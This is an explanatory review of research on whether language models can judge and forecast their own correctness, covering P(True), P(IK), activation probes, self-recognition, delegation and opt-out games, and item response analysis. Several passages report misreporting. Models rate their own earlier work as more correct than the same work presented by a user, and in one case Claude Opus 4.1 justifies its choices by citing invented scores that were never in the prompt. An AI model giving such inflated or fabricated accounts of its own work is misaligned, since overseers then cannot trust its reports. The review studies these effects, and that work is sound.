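In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B answer, in their own words, questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. They then trained each model further to estimate the probability that a new answer was right, once on about 10,000 of its own graded answers and once on about as many from the other model. The AUROCs were as follows.

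| Author of the answers | Qwen as judge | Llama as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.838 | 0.784 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.875 | 0.788 |

Both models judged Llama's answers better than Qwen's, Llama slightly and Qwen by a larger margin, so Llama's answers were probably easier to judge. The own-answer advantage is about −0.02, and about −0.01 for a smaller pair, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Neither result suggests that models have special insight into their own answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute Qwen's better judgements to its greater knowledge, since it answered 83.5% of the MMLU questions correctly and Llama answered 78.3%.

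Because the extra training might have obscured any ability the models already had to assess themselves, Xiao and colleagues also tested five smaller models without it. Each model judged the answers of all five. The table compares each judge's AUROC on its own answers with its average AUROC on the other four models' answers.

| Judge | Own answers | Other models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.633 | 0.528 |
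| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.695 | 0.719 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.717 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.794 | 0.827 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.587 | 0.685 |
| Average | 0.685 | 0.694 |

On average, the models were no better at judging their own answers than other models' answers. Mistral did better on its own answers, but so did every other judge on Mistral's answers, which explains part of its lead. Gemma showed the opposite pattern. Qwen3 8B was the best judge of all five models' answers. On Mistral's answers it reached an AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.633 for Mistral itself.

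These averages could hide a small amount of private information. A judge that knows the right answer has little need for clues about the model that wrote the answer, so any advantage might appear only on questions where the judge doesn't know the right answer. For predictions made from the question alone, *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found an advantage of about 5% for a model's own activations, but only on factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Comparing answer judgements on such questions would be a stricter test than averaging over all questions.

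Models may even have a disadvantage with their own mistakes. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to social science. They let each judge write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and they measured its usefulness by the formula

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

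Of Gemma's trivia answers, 75.5% were right overall and 82% of the accepted ones were right, so the gain is 6.5 percentage points. Lu and colleagues found that gains were smallest when models judged their own answers, larger when they judged answers from related models, and largest when they judged answers from other model families. More accurate models tended to accept more of the wrong answers that they or related models had given.

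Lu and colleagues reported a weaker form of the same effect between different models. They measured how similar two models' solutions were and found that a judge accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were like its own. This supports the fact-checking account, because shared mistakes can explain the pattern even if no judge recognises who wrote an answer. A model that wrongly identifies Monroe as the third president will accept that answer from itself and from any other model that makes the same mistake.

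### Recognising one's own writing

The fact-checking argument relied partly on models having no marker for their own words. But a model might recognise its own text by its style, as a person might recognise an old essay they wrote without seeing their name on it.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that chat models respond differently to their own text than to other models' text. They had five models answer the same 20 prompts, then gave every model all the responses and measured the entropy of its next-token probabilities as it processed them. Entropy is low when a model concentrates its probability on a few tokens. Each model had lower entropy on its own responses than on any other model's. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (a unit of entropy) in those with about 70 billion.

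Llama 3.1 70B showed no such difference before its chat training. Kadavath and colleagues worked mostly with models that had no chat training, so the claim that models cannot tell their own words from others' may fit the models of 2022 better than current ones.

This kind of recognition need not involve any idea of authorship. Asvin G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to an internal representation of how surprising each incoming token is. A model finds its own text unsurprising because it would have written something similar, but it could find another author's text equally unsurprising. They also found that models can report when someone else has written the beginning of their reply, but through a different mechanism that becomes active only just before the report.

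Researchers who ask models directly whether they wrote a text get conflicting results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews several such studies. Panickssery and colleagues found that models had some ability to distinguish their own text from that of people and other models, while Davidson and colleagues found that models picked the answer they judged best, whoever had written it. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes a study in which the chat version of Llama 3 8B recognised its own text but the version without chat training did poorly. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models had to identify which of ten models had written a text, and their accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing.

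Panickssery and colleagues also found that models that recognise their own text better tend to prefer it more. Familiarity could cause both the recognition and the preference. In a study by Wataoka and colleagues, models gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them, which would favour their own writing even if they didn't recognise it. The preference may also be justified, because a better model's answers often deserve higher scores. Recognition by style can hardly affect how models judge the shortest answers, because two models that both write "James Monroe" have produced identical text.

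### The same answer in another part of the conversation

Chat models have one cue to who wrote an answer, the formatting that separates the user's messages from the model's replies. Moving an answer between the two changes its apparent author but not its wording.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models rated the same work as more correct when it appeared in their own earlier reply than when a user presented it. Just telling a model that it had written the work had little effect. The models also became worse at distinguishing correct work from incorrect work, so the higher ratings reflect bias rather than better insight into their own work.

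Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, used a similar design to study corrections. Each model received a mistake, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or at the start of its own reply, and then continued the conversation. Tsui compared how often the model reached the right answer in the two cases:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after a mistake in its own reply ÷ accuracy after the same mistake in the user's message)

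Across 14 models that don't reason before answering, the average blind spot was 64.5%. If a model with that blind spot recovered from 80% of the mistakes in users' messages, it would recover from about 28% of the mistakes in its own replies.

The models could often find the mistakes they had ignored. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after a mistake in the model's reply, the blind spot shrank by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which rarely include self-corrections. A model trained on few self-corrections is unlikely to write one, even if it could judge the statement correctly. The experiment therefore measured whether models correct mistakes without being asked, whereas a P(True) prompt is an explicit request to judge an answer.

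The effect is also smaller for real mistakes than for planted ones. When Tsui moved mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected into a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui limits the conclusion to a statement's position in the conversation, because the experiment can't separate position from authorship.

Just seeing its earlier answer can make a model more confident in that answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then let it choose again, sometimes with advice that supposedly came from another model. In half of the conditions, they hid its first answer by replacing it with "xx". Gemma switched 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden, but only 13.1% when it was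 visible. Seeing the first answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Gemma did not simply copy the answer it saw. In a much easier task, identifying which of two numbers was even, the researchers sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these wrong answers, compared with 8.8% of the answers it had actually given. These comparisons varied whether the answer was visible and whether it was right, but not who had written it, so they don't show that Gemma's extra confidence came from having written the answer itself.

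The original form of P(True) avoids some of these problems because it quotes the answer in a new prompt, much as if someone else had written it, instead of leaving it in the model's own reply. This makes it a fairer check of the facts, but it also removes cues that the model wrote the answer, and the model might need those cues to make a judgement about itself.

### When the author's identity is evidence

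Knowing who wrote an answer can improve a judgement even if the judge is interested only in the facts. Gemma accepted 98% of its right trivia answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Suppose it accepts answers by other authors at the same rates. If an author is usually right with probability r, then the probability that an accepted answer is right is

P(right | accepted) = 0.98r ÷ [0.98r + 0.68(1 − r)]

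| How often the author is right | Accepted answer is right | Rejected answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 38% | 3% |
| 75.5% (Gemma's own rate) | 82% | 16% |
| 90% | 93% | 36% |

Even after the verdict, the chance that an answer is right depends mostly on its author's usual accuracy. An accepted answer from the weakest author is still probably wrong, and a rejected answer from the best one has about a one-in-three chance of being right. Acceptance is weak evidence because it multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only 0.98 ÷ 0.68, or about 1.44, whoever the author is.

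The calculation assumes that Gemma accepts right answers at the same rate whoever wrote them, and wrong answers likewise, which is probably not exactly true. When Kumaran and colleagues planted wrong answers, Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible ones but only 11% of the clearly wrong ones. A weak author's mistakes may be more obvious. If Gemma accepted only 11% of the weakest author's wrong answers, an accepted answer from that author would be right 79% of the time instead of 38%. The author's accuracy would still matter, but much less.

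A judge may also have already taken into account who wrote the answer. If Gemma readily accepts its own answers because it has learned that it is usually right about trivia, factoring in its usual accuracy again would count the same evidence twice.

A judge that changes its rating of an answer when it learns who wrote it isn't necessarily biased, because the author's reliability is evidence about whether the answer is correct. Xiao and colleagues found that knowing the author helped slightly. They trained a version of Qwen3 8B on graded answers from eight models, and gave it the question, the chosen option and the name of the model that had chosen it. When they left out the names, its accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.3% and its AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847.

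A model could apply such evidence to itself if it knew both that it had written an answer and how often it was right about similar questions. That would be self-knowledge in an ordinary sense, but it would not be privileged, because anyone who had kept a record of the model's answers could do the same. The wording of a response also gives any reader useful information. In the experiments by Xiao and colleagues, judges were more accurate when they saw the full response than when they saw only the chosen option.

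A model can learn to judge its own answers better from several models' graded answers than from its own alone. The version of Qwen3 8B that had learned from all eight models judged Qwen3 8B's answers with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a version that had learned only from Qwen3 8B's answers. The comparison is uneven because the first version had seen eight times as many graded answers, but learning only from its own answers did not make up for the second version having seen fewer.

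### Information about how the answer came about

A more serious challenge to the fact-checking account is that the evaluation might reflect how the model retrieved the answer. People often trust a name less if they struggled to remember it. A fact-checker who sees only the name doesn't have this clue.

Gemma's state after an answer may contain something similar, since it weakly predicted whether Gemma could correct a mistake. A signal about the answer alone would not obviously contain this information, because correcting "Monroe" depends on what else Gemma can retrieve.

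A model that reads its answer in a new prompt has only the text, with no record of how it produced it. It can still process the question again and, in effect, repeat some of the retrieval, which may show how reliably it can recall the relevant facts. A different model reading the same text would rely on its own retrieval instead, so the original model may still have an advantage in judging the answer.

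Testing for that advantage requires comparing the model with an outsider. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a more reliable process than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their experiments, models were no better at working out their own temperature setting than that of other models. Xiao and colleagues found that another model of similar size usually judged a model's answers as well as the model itself did. Jang and colleagues found that a readout fitted to a model's judgements of its own answers worked almost as well on another model's answers. If Gemma's signal includes information about its own retrieval, that information has not yet made its judgements of its own answers better than an outsider's.

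### Three claims about self-knowledge

Part of the disagreement about P(True) comes from the vocabulary. Liu and colleagues found that researchers use "metacognition" for everything from a model revising its own output to a model assessing whether it knows something. "Self-knowledge" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that a model makes judgements about itself, has a separate evaluation signal, or has privileged access.

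These claims are independent. An accountant who checks a colleague's sums makes a separate evaluation, but of the sums rather than the colleague's mind. A person who knows from old school reports that they are bad at geography is judging themselves, but anyone else could read the same reports. A model might use information that no outsider has without representing that information as being about itself.

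The error-detection experiments are good evidence for a separate evaluation signal, at least in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 7B. This signal is compatible with transparency because it could be a second assessment of the facts.

There is much less support for privileged access, the idea that models have useful private information about their own answers. If they did, they should judge those answers better than other equally capable models do. In the cross-model comparisons they did not, and they often rated their own wrong answers too highly. These results don't rule out a small advantage on questions that only some models can answer, but P(True) alone is not evidence of one.

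The hardest claim to establish is that P(True) involves a judgement about oneself. For this, Singh and colleagues require that a model represent something about its own processing, such as that it guessed an answer. They point out that using internal information is not enough. A model that classifies the sentiment of a film review uses its internal states throughout, but nobody concludes that it is introspecting on them.

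Accurate reports about internal states are not enough either. In earlier work at Anthropic, Lindsey altered the activations of Claude models, which sometimes reported the change. Singh and colleagues ran a similar experiment on four other models and added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. In this condition too, the models often reported that someone had altered their activations, although nobody had. They may have detected only that something was unusual. A model could similarly judge its answer wrong whenever the answer fits the question badly, without representing anything about how it arrived at that answer.

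## How a model forecasts success from the question alone

A forecast made before the model answers can draw only on the question and what the model computes while processing it. Language models have no built-in output for this forecast, so "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" added one, called P(IK), and trained it.

### Training a forecast

Kadavath and colleagues added a "value head", which turns the activations at a token into a single probability. A new head outputs nothing meaningful until someone trains it, which they did in four steps:

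1. Take a trivia question, and put ten other trivia questions with their answers in front of it so that the model replies in the expected format.
2. Sample 30 answers at temperature 1 and mark each one right or wrong against the answer key.
3. Add 30 copies of the question to the training data, one per sampled answer. Label a copy "I know" if that answer was right and "I don't know" if it was wrong.
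4. Train the head and the whole model together to predict the label, using only the head's output at the last token of the question.

The training data contain the labels but not the sampled answers, so the head has to predict success from the question. The contradictory labels are deliberate. Suppose 18 of the 30 answers to the question about the third president are right. If the head outputs p, its total loss on the 30 copies is

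loss = −18 log p − 12 log(1 − p)

This is smallest at p = 18/30, or 0.6. Training pushes the output towards the success rate even though every label is either 0 or 1. To forecast success on a new question, the researchers run the model once and read the head's output at the last token.

Because training adjusted the whole model, not just the head, a good forecast shows that a model can learn from thousands of graded questions to predict its own success, but not that it could make such predictions before this training.

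Kadavath and colleagues also tried training models to state the forecast in words. They asked "With what confidence could you answer this question?" and trained the model to reply with a multiple of 10%. They hoped a few examples in the prompt would then adapt the forecast to a new task. Early experiments showed no major gains, so they kept the value head.

### From trivia to other tasks

On new trivia questions, the largest model's forecasts were very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. The researchers then used the trivia-trained model to forecast success at arithmetic, filling in missing words in stories, writing short Python functions and solving maths word problems. For comparison, they trained a second version on all of these tasks except the word problems.

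| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing words in stories | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

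The trivia-trained forecast did better than chance on every new task, and larger models transferred better than smaller ones. The forecast's AUROC was even higher on arithmetic than on trivia. The arithmetic problems range from "4 plus 9" to "622 × 363 − 596", which probably makes them easy to rank.

Calibration transferred much less well. Although the forecast ranked arithmetic problems more accurately than trivia questions, its Brier score on them was worse because the probabilities were wrong. On the story task, the model gave uniformly low forecasts and had a Brier score of 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always forecasting 0.5. The trivia-trained forecasts were mostly too low on new tasks.

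Neither version had trained on word problems, but training on more tasks still raised the AUROC on them from 0.624 to 0.752. However, the forecasts went from mostly too low to too high. The Brier scores for word problems also look better than they should, because the model failed most of these problems, so a low forecast was usually close to the outcome.

### Adding a source or a hint

A success rate depends on the whole prompt, so a good forecast should change when the prompt contains useful information. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", Kadavath and colleagues' 52-billion-parameter model forecast an 18% chance of success. The forecast rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although the model had trained only on questions without sources.

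The trivia dataset comes with relevant Wikipedia articles, and adding one to the prompt also raised the average forecast. Short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in a short text. The forecast therefore depends on both what the model has memorised and what it can look up in its prompt.

A forecast might rise like this just because the prompt contains text on the right subject. The researchers tested this with hints for word problems. Good hints were correct worked solutions cut off at various points, bad hints were the model's own attempts that led to a wrong answer, and irrelevant hints were solutions to other problems.

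Longer good hints generally produced higher forecasts. Irrelevant hints lowered the forecast. Bad hints produced lower forecasts than good ones, though these were still somewhat too high. Good and bad hints share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so the difference between their forecasts suggests that the forecast depends partly on whether the hint's reasoning is sound.

When the hint is a full worked solution, it ends with an answer, so predicting success is close to judging whether that answer is right. The bad hints also contained mistakes that the model finds plausible, as its own wrong answers do.

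### Reading a forecast from an unchanged model

Training a whole model to forecast success doesn't show what its activations contained before the training. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) investigated this by using probes on six open-weight models without changing the models' parameters. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

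They recorded each model's activations at the end of the question, before the first answer token. The model then answered at temperature 0, and they marked the answer right or wrong. Like the readout that Jang and colleagues used for answer judgements, the probe scores an activation h by its position between the average for right answers (μ₁) and the average for wrong ones (μ₀). With w = μ₁ − μ₀ and μ as the midpoint between them, the score is

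score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

The score can rank questions, but it is not a probability, so it has no calibration. It predicts whether a single answer is right, whereas the 2022 target was the share of right answers among many samples.

The researchers used 10,000 trivia questions to choose the best layer for each model. Probes on early layers did poorly, and performance levelled off around the middle of the network. About 160 trivia questions were enough to find a direction w that gave a robust probe, and training on 2,560 worked as well as training on the full set of more than 48,000.

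They then tested the trivia-trained probes on five other datasets. Three asked which country a city is in, when a notable person was born, and which country won an Olympic gold medal. The other two contained arithmetic problems and maths word problems. They compared the probes with two other forecasts. One came from a text-based predictor, which classified questions using a numerical summary from a separate OpenAI model and had no access to the answering model's activations. The other was a percentage that the answering model stated in words. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models.

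| Dataset | Probe | Text-based predictor | Forecast in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The probes transferred better than the text-based predictor to every new dataset except the word problems. On trivia itself, the text-based predictor did slightly better on average, and a more flexible version built from decision trees beat the probe for all six models, with AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.90. The wording of a question can therefore be enough to forecast success on familiar kinds of question. This is one reason to ask whether forecasts track anything beyond difficulty.

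As in 2022, the probe's ranking of questions transferred better than the scale of its scores. For Ministral 8B, the trivia-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.84 on city questions. But when the researchers used a cut-off from the trivia data to sort those questions into "right" and "wrong", the accuracy was only 50%. A probe trained on city questions reached 77% accuracy.

### Where the probes failed

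The trivia-trained probes performed close to chance on word problems, with AUROCs from 0.50 to 0.60. The same probes worked well on plain arithmetic, so numbers alone can't explain the poor results. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models may represent success at recalling facts and success at mathematical reasoning along different directions.

The prompts may explain part of the failure. Their example solutions gave a final number with no working, which encouraged the models to answer multi-step problems immediately, and they got only 11 to 44% of these problems right. The result may therefore not apply to models that work through a problem before answering.

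The failure is also one of transfer, because probes trained and tested on the same kind of question did reasonably well on all the datasets, including the word problems. The activations therefore held some relevant information that the trivia direction missed. Directions trained on the smaller datasets were mostly close to perpendicular to each other, which suggests that some of them picked up features specific to one dataset.

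Some models occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt told them to give an answer in a set format. The probe gave these questions lower scores along the trivia direction than questions the models answered incorrectly. The training data counted both kinds of reply as wrong, so the probe had not learned this difference from its labels.

### Forecasts in words

The six models' stated forecasts were much less informative than the probes. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues asked each model how confident it was that it could answer a question correctly, and told it to reply with only a percentage. On trivia, the forecasts had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.64, compared with 0.73 to 0.83 for the probes.

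In the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, stated forecasts did better than the probe on arithmetic, with an AUROC of 0.91 compared with 0.84, but worse on trivia, with 0.58 compared with 0.83. Perhaps the model could use the general knowledge that multiplying large numbers is harder than adding small ones, while trivia questions offer fewer clues of this kind. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these figures are weak evidence of how well current models forecast in words.

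Because researchers train a probe with labels that the model doesn't have, the probe can show that the model's activations contain information without showing that the model uses it or can report it. On trivia, Llama 3.3 70B's activations contained information about its success that was mostly missing from the percentages it gave.

A model that forecasts badly in words might still use the information when it decides whether to say "I don't know", so a bad verbal forecast doesn't rule out use. The alignment between the probe and those replies is consistent with use, but both could depend on something else, such as how famous a person is. A choice that depends on the forecast would be stronger evidence, and seeing that choice change when the activations are changed would be stronger still.

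### Answering or handing over the question

Psychologists can't ask a monkey how confident it is, so they let it skip difficult trials and see which ones it skips. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) adapts this method for language models.

In the "Delegate Game", a model either answers a question or hands it to a simulated teammate, and tries to maximise the number of questions the team gets right. At the start, the prompt lists 50 earlier questions and shows which ones the teammate got right, so the model can estimate the teammate's accuracy.

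If the teammate is right with probability t, the model's best policy is to answer whenever its own chance of success is above t. Suppose the model has a 90% chance on half of the questions and a 10% chance on the other half, and the teammate is right 50% of the time. The team would score 50% whether the model answered every question or handed them all over. It would score 70% if the model answered only the questions it was likely to get right and handed over the rest. To do this, the model needs some kind of forecast of its own success, although it never has to state one.

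Ackerman tested 17 models on science questions and obscure factual questions, in multiple-choice and short-answer versions. Each model had already answered every question without a teammate in a separate test. Ackerman then measured how strongly a model's decision to answer correlated with having been right in that test, after controlling for surface cues such as the topic, the length of the question and the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

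Many models showed a real but weak relationship, with a maximum correlation of 0.3, but few showed it on all four sets of questions. The correlation was higher, nearly 0.5 for the best model, when Ackerman compared the decisions with the entropy of the model's earlier answer probabilities, a measure of its uncertainty. This comparison is fairer when a model is confident in a wrong answer, because its decision can match its confidence perfectly and still be wrong.

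Surface cues often predicted the decisions as well as the model's earlier accuracy or uncertainty did. Some cues misled the models. Several models were more likely to hand over questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on those questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team scored higher than either member would have alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the four sets.

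Whether a model answers a question or hands it to a teammate also depends on how willing the model is to give questions up. Some models rarely handed over a question even when the teammate had answered all 50 earlier questions correctly, and OpenAI's models were especially inclined to answer. Such a model might forecast its own success well but seldom act on the forecast.

The decisions still revealed more about the models' uncertainty than their stated forecasts did. When Ackerman asked the same models how confident they were that they would get a question right, their replies usually depended more on surface cues and less on their earlier uncertainty than their decisions had. The models' explanations for their decisions were even less reliable. Claude Opus 4.1 justified some of its choices by citing its score on the first 50 questions, which was never in the prompt. It made up a score of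 22% in one case and 64% in another.

### Opting out of a question

Ackerman's correlations don't show what causes the decisions. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) went further in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* by changing a model's activations. They first gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. Later they repeated the questions with a fifth option for declining to answer, and told the models to choose it if they saw no clearly correct answer.

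GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in the first round. When a fifth option allowed it to decline, it declined 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its first-round confidence, measured by the probability of the option it chose, was the best predictor of which questions it would decline. Each 0.1 increase in confidence lowered the chance of declining by about 12 percentage points. This effect was about ten times as large as that of question difficulty, which the researchers measured by how often GPT-4o got a question right when they shuffled the options.

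They then used steering on Gemma 3 27B. They found a direction for confidence by comparing questions on which Gemma strongly preferred answering over declining with questions on which this preference was weak. Gemma had answered all of these questions correctly. On 500 other questions, it declined 28.2% of the time without steering. Pushing its activations towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and pushing towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

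This shows that something in Gemma's activations controls whether it declines, but that may not be purely confidence. The researchers built the direction from low-confidence and high-confidence questions, which also differed in how likely Gemma was to decline. The average probability of the fifth option was 0.27 in the low-confidence group and 0.12 in the high-confidence group, so the direction could partly represent a tendency to pick that option.

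Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the steering effect to a shift of probability from declining to the real answers. But at temperature 0, Gemma declines exactly when the fifth option is more probable than each of the other four, so the shift is almost the same thing as the decision it is supposed to explain. The first-round measurements are better evidence that confidence matters, because the researchers took them before the fifth option existed and they predicted the later decisions in all four models.

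In a final experiment, the models were told to answer only if their confidence was above a given threshold. They declined more often at higher thresholds, but they didn't follow the instruction exactly. At a threshold of 46%, GPT-4o declined about half the time when its confidence was 80%, although a model that followed the rule would always have answered.

### Whether the choice comes before the answer

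A model may decline a question because it has first worked out an answer that seems weak, rather than because it has forecast failure from the question alone. Something close to this happened in the opt-out study, where the model used a single token to choose among four possible answers and a fifth option to decline.

Kumaran and colleagues used probes to find out when Gemma's confidence appeared. The probes did not detect it at the last token of the question, before the options. After the options, at the colon just before the answer, the activations explained 58% of the variance in Gemma's probability-based confidence and 39% of the variance in the confidence it later stated in words. Gemma's confidence therefore came from processing the options, not from the question alone. The activations at the end of the question did slightly help predict which questions Gemma would decline, with an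 AUROC of about 0.6 after the researchers controlled for both kinds of confidence.

This is consistent with the success of question-only probes on trivia, because the models in those experiments were not given answer options. Confidence in a multiple-choice answer depends on the options, since someone who doesn't know who won an obscure award may still be able to rule out three of the four names.

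The standard Delegate Game has a similar problem. The model replies with either an answer or the letter for handing the question over, so both are candidates for the first token. If an answer is probable enough, the model could output it without assessing whether it knows the answer. To rule this out, Ackerman ran a version in which the model first outputs only its decision, and sees the question again later if it has chosen to answer. In the models tested, the relationship between uncertainty and the decision weakened but generally remained.

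In this version, the model makes its choice before it writes an answer, but it may already have computed one. The same is true of P(IK) and the question-only probes. They use activations at the last token before the answer, where the model also produces the probabilities for the first answer token. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?", a model that gives "Charles" a probability of 0.8 has already computed much of its answer. A forecast at that point might depend on how strongly the model favors one answer, or on a more general signal that the topic is familiar. To separate these, one could find the layer at which the answer first becomes readable and test whether the forecast is readable at an earlier layer.

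## Whether the forecast is about the model or about the question's difficulty

A forecast can be accurate without containing any information specific to the model that makes it. Almost every language model can name the capital of France, but almost none can name the runner-up in an obscure regional election. A model that has learned which questions are hard for models in general could forecast its own success well, much as an experienced teacher can guess which exam questions a new student will miss. Kadavath and colleagues raised this possibility when they introduced the forecast, and it is still the main alternative to the view that forecasts draw on self-knowledge.

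Item response theory, a method that psychologists developed to analyse exam results, offers a way to separate the possibilities. In its simplest form, a person's chance of answering correctly depends only on the person's ability and the question's difficulty. Adding a term for the particular pairing of model and question gives

log-odds of success = model's ability − question's difficulty + model-specific remainder

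where the log-odds of a probability p are log[p ÷ (1 − p)]. The remainder is positive if a model does better on a question than its general ability would suggest, perhaps because its training data happened to include the relevant page. A forecast that reflects only difficulty and general ability contains no knowledge of which particular facts the model has learned. For that, it must also reflect the remainder.

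High scores across a whole set of questions don't show that a forecast is about the model rather than the question's difficulty. Ashuach and colleagues found that models of similar size agree on about 80% of factual questions, meaning that both are right or both are wrong. Suppose models A and B each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and agree on 80. Then both are right on 60, both are wrong on 20, and each succeeds alone on 10. A forecast of A's success based only on which questions B gets right would have an AUROC of 0.76. That is close to the 0.78 that question-only probes achieved on trivia.

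Singh and colleagues argue that a test of introspection must not be solvable from cues in the input. They re-examined an experiment in which models had to predict labels derived from their own hidden states, and found that classifiers given only the input did as well as the models.

The most informative questions are those that one model gets right and another gets wrong. A question's general difficulty is the same for both models, so it can't explain why only one succeeded. If the models also have similar overall ability, a forecaster that predicts which one will succeed must be using more specific information about the models.

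### Two models with different training data

Kadavath and colleagues ran this test in 2022 on two models, A and B, with the same architecture and 12 billion parameters. The developers had trained one on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and the other on a single copy of it mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The researchers then trained each model to forecast its own success on trivia questions. The test set included 650 questions that only A answered correctly and 826 that only B answered correctly. The table gives the average forecasts for these questions.

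| Forecaster | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher forecasts to the questions that it alone got right. Comparing the two models on the same questions removes the effect of difficulty, and averaging the two comparisons also removes any general optimism in one of them:

½ [(0.463 − 0.409) + (0.477 − 0.408)] ≈ 0.06

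The forecasts therefore contained some information specific to the model, but it moved the average by only about six percentage points. If a model counts as getting a question right when more than half of its sampled answers are correct, a perfect forecaster would average above 0.5 on the questions it got right and below 0.5 on those it got wrong. All four averages in the table were below 0.5.

The result also doesn't show where the six points came from. Each model had trained on thousands of its own graded answers, and another model might have learned just as much from them. To test whether a model has an advantage in forecasting its own performance, the researchers trained both models on both sets of graded answers and compared the forecasts.

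| Starting model | AUROC, predicting A's success | AUROC, predicting B's success |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8633 | 0.8460 |
| Model B | 0.8631 | 0.8717 |

B learned to predict A's success as well as A did, but A was worse than B at predicting B's success, by about 0.026. Averaged over the two records, a model's advantage in predicting its own success was about 0.013. The researchers found a similar pattern on only the questions where the models differed, and described the results as mixed but encouraging. An advantage that appears in only one of two models is weak evidence.

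### A shared scale

The 2022 test used trained forecasts from two closely related models. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) studied forecasts from 20 commercial and open-weight models that had not been trained to make them. They use "individuated metacognition" to mean a model's ability to assess its own chances question by question, in a way specific to that model and without trying to solve the problem. The models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the six sets of questions covered general knowledge, academic subjects, legal contracts, two levels of competition mathematics and scientific programming. Before attempting each question, a model had to give a brief explanation and then state, yes or no, whether it could answer correctly.

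Moran and Whiting first looked at whether the models' forecasts followed a common pattern. Simple agreement between two models is a poor measure of this, because some models answer "yes" much more readily than others. Suppose two models rank questions by difficulty in the same order, from 1 to 10, but one answers "yes" up to level 8 and the other only up to level 4. They disagree on every question from level 5 to level 8, always in the same direction. Moran and Whiting therefore used the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each yes or no depends on whether a hidden continuous score is above the model's own threshold. The correlation would be 1 for these two models, because they rank the questions identically.

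A single component explained 55% of the variation in the models' hidden scores on general knowledge and 48% on the academic questions. The models mostly seemed to share one scale of difficulty and differ in their thresholds on it. The pattern was less clear for legal contracts, where the strongest component explained 36% and a second one 31%. For mathematics and programming, the data violated the method's assumptions or followed no single scale, and Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

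This common scale only roughly predicted which questions the models would get right. For general knowledge questions, a question's position on it correlated at 0.59 with its position on a similar scale built from the models' results. The correlation fell to 0.23 without the questions that nearly all models got right or wrong, or that nearly all forecast the same way. So the models share an impression of difficulty that is most accurate for very easy and very hard questions.

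### Comparing forecasts in pairs

A common scale doesn't rule out self-knowledge, since some variation remained outside it. Moran and Whiting therefore compared the models two at a time. For models A and B, the test works as follows:

1. Record each model's forecast for every question as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".
2. Record each model's result as 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. For every question, subtract B's forecast from A's, and B's result from A's. Each difference is −1, 0 or 1.
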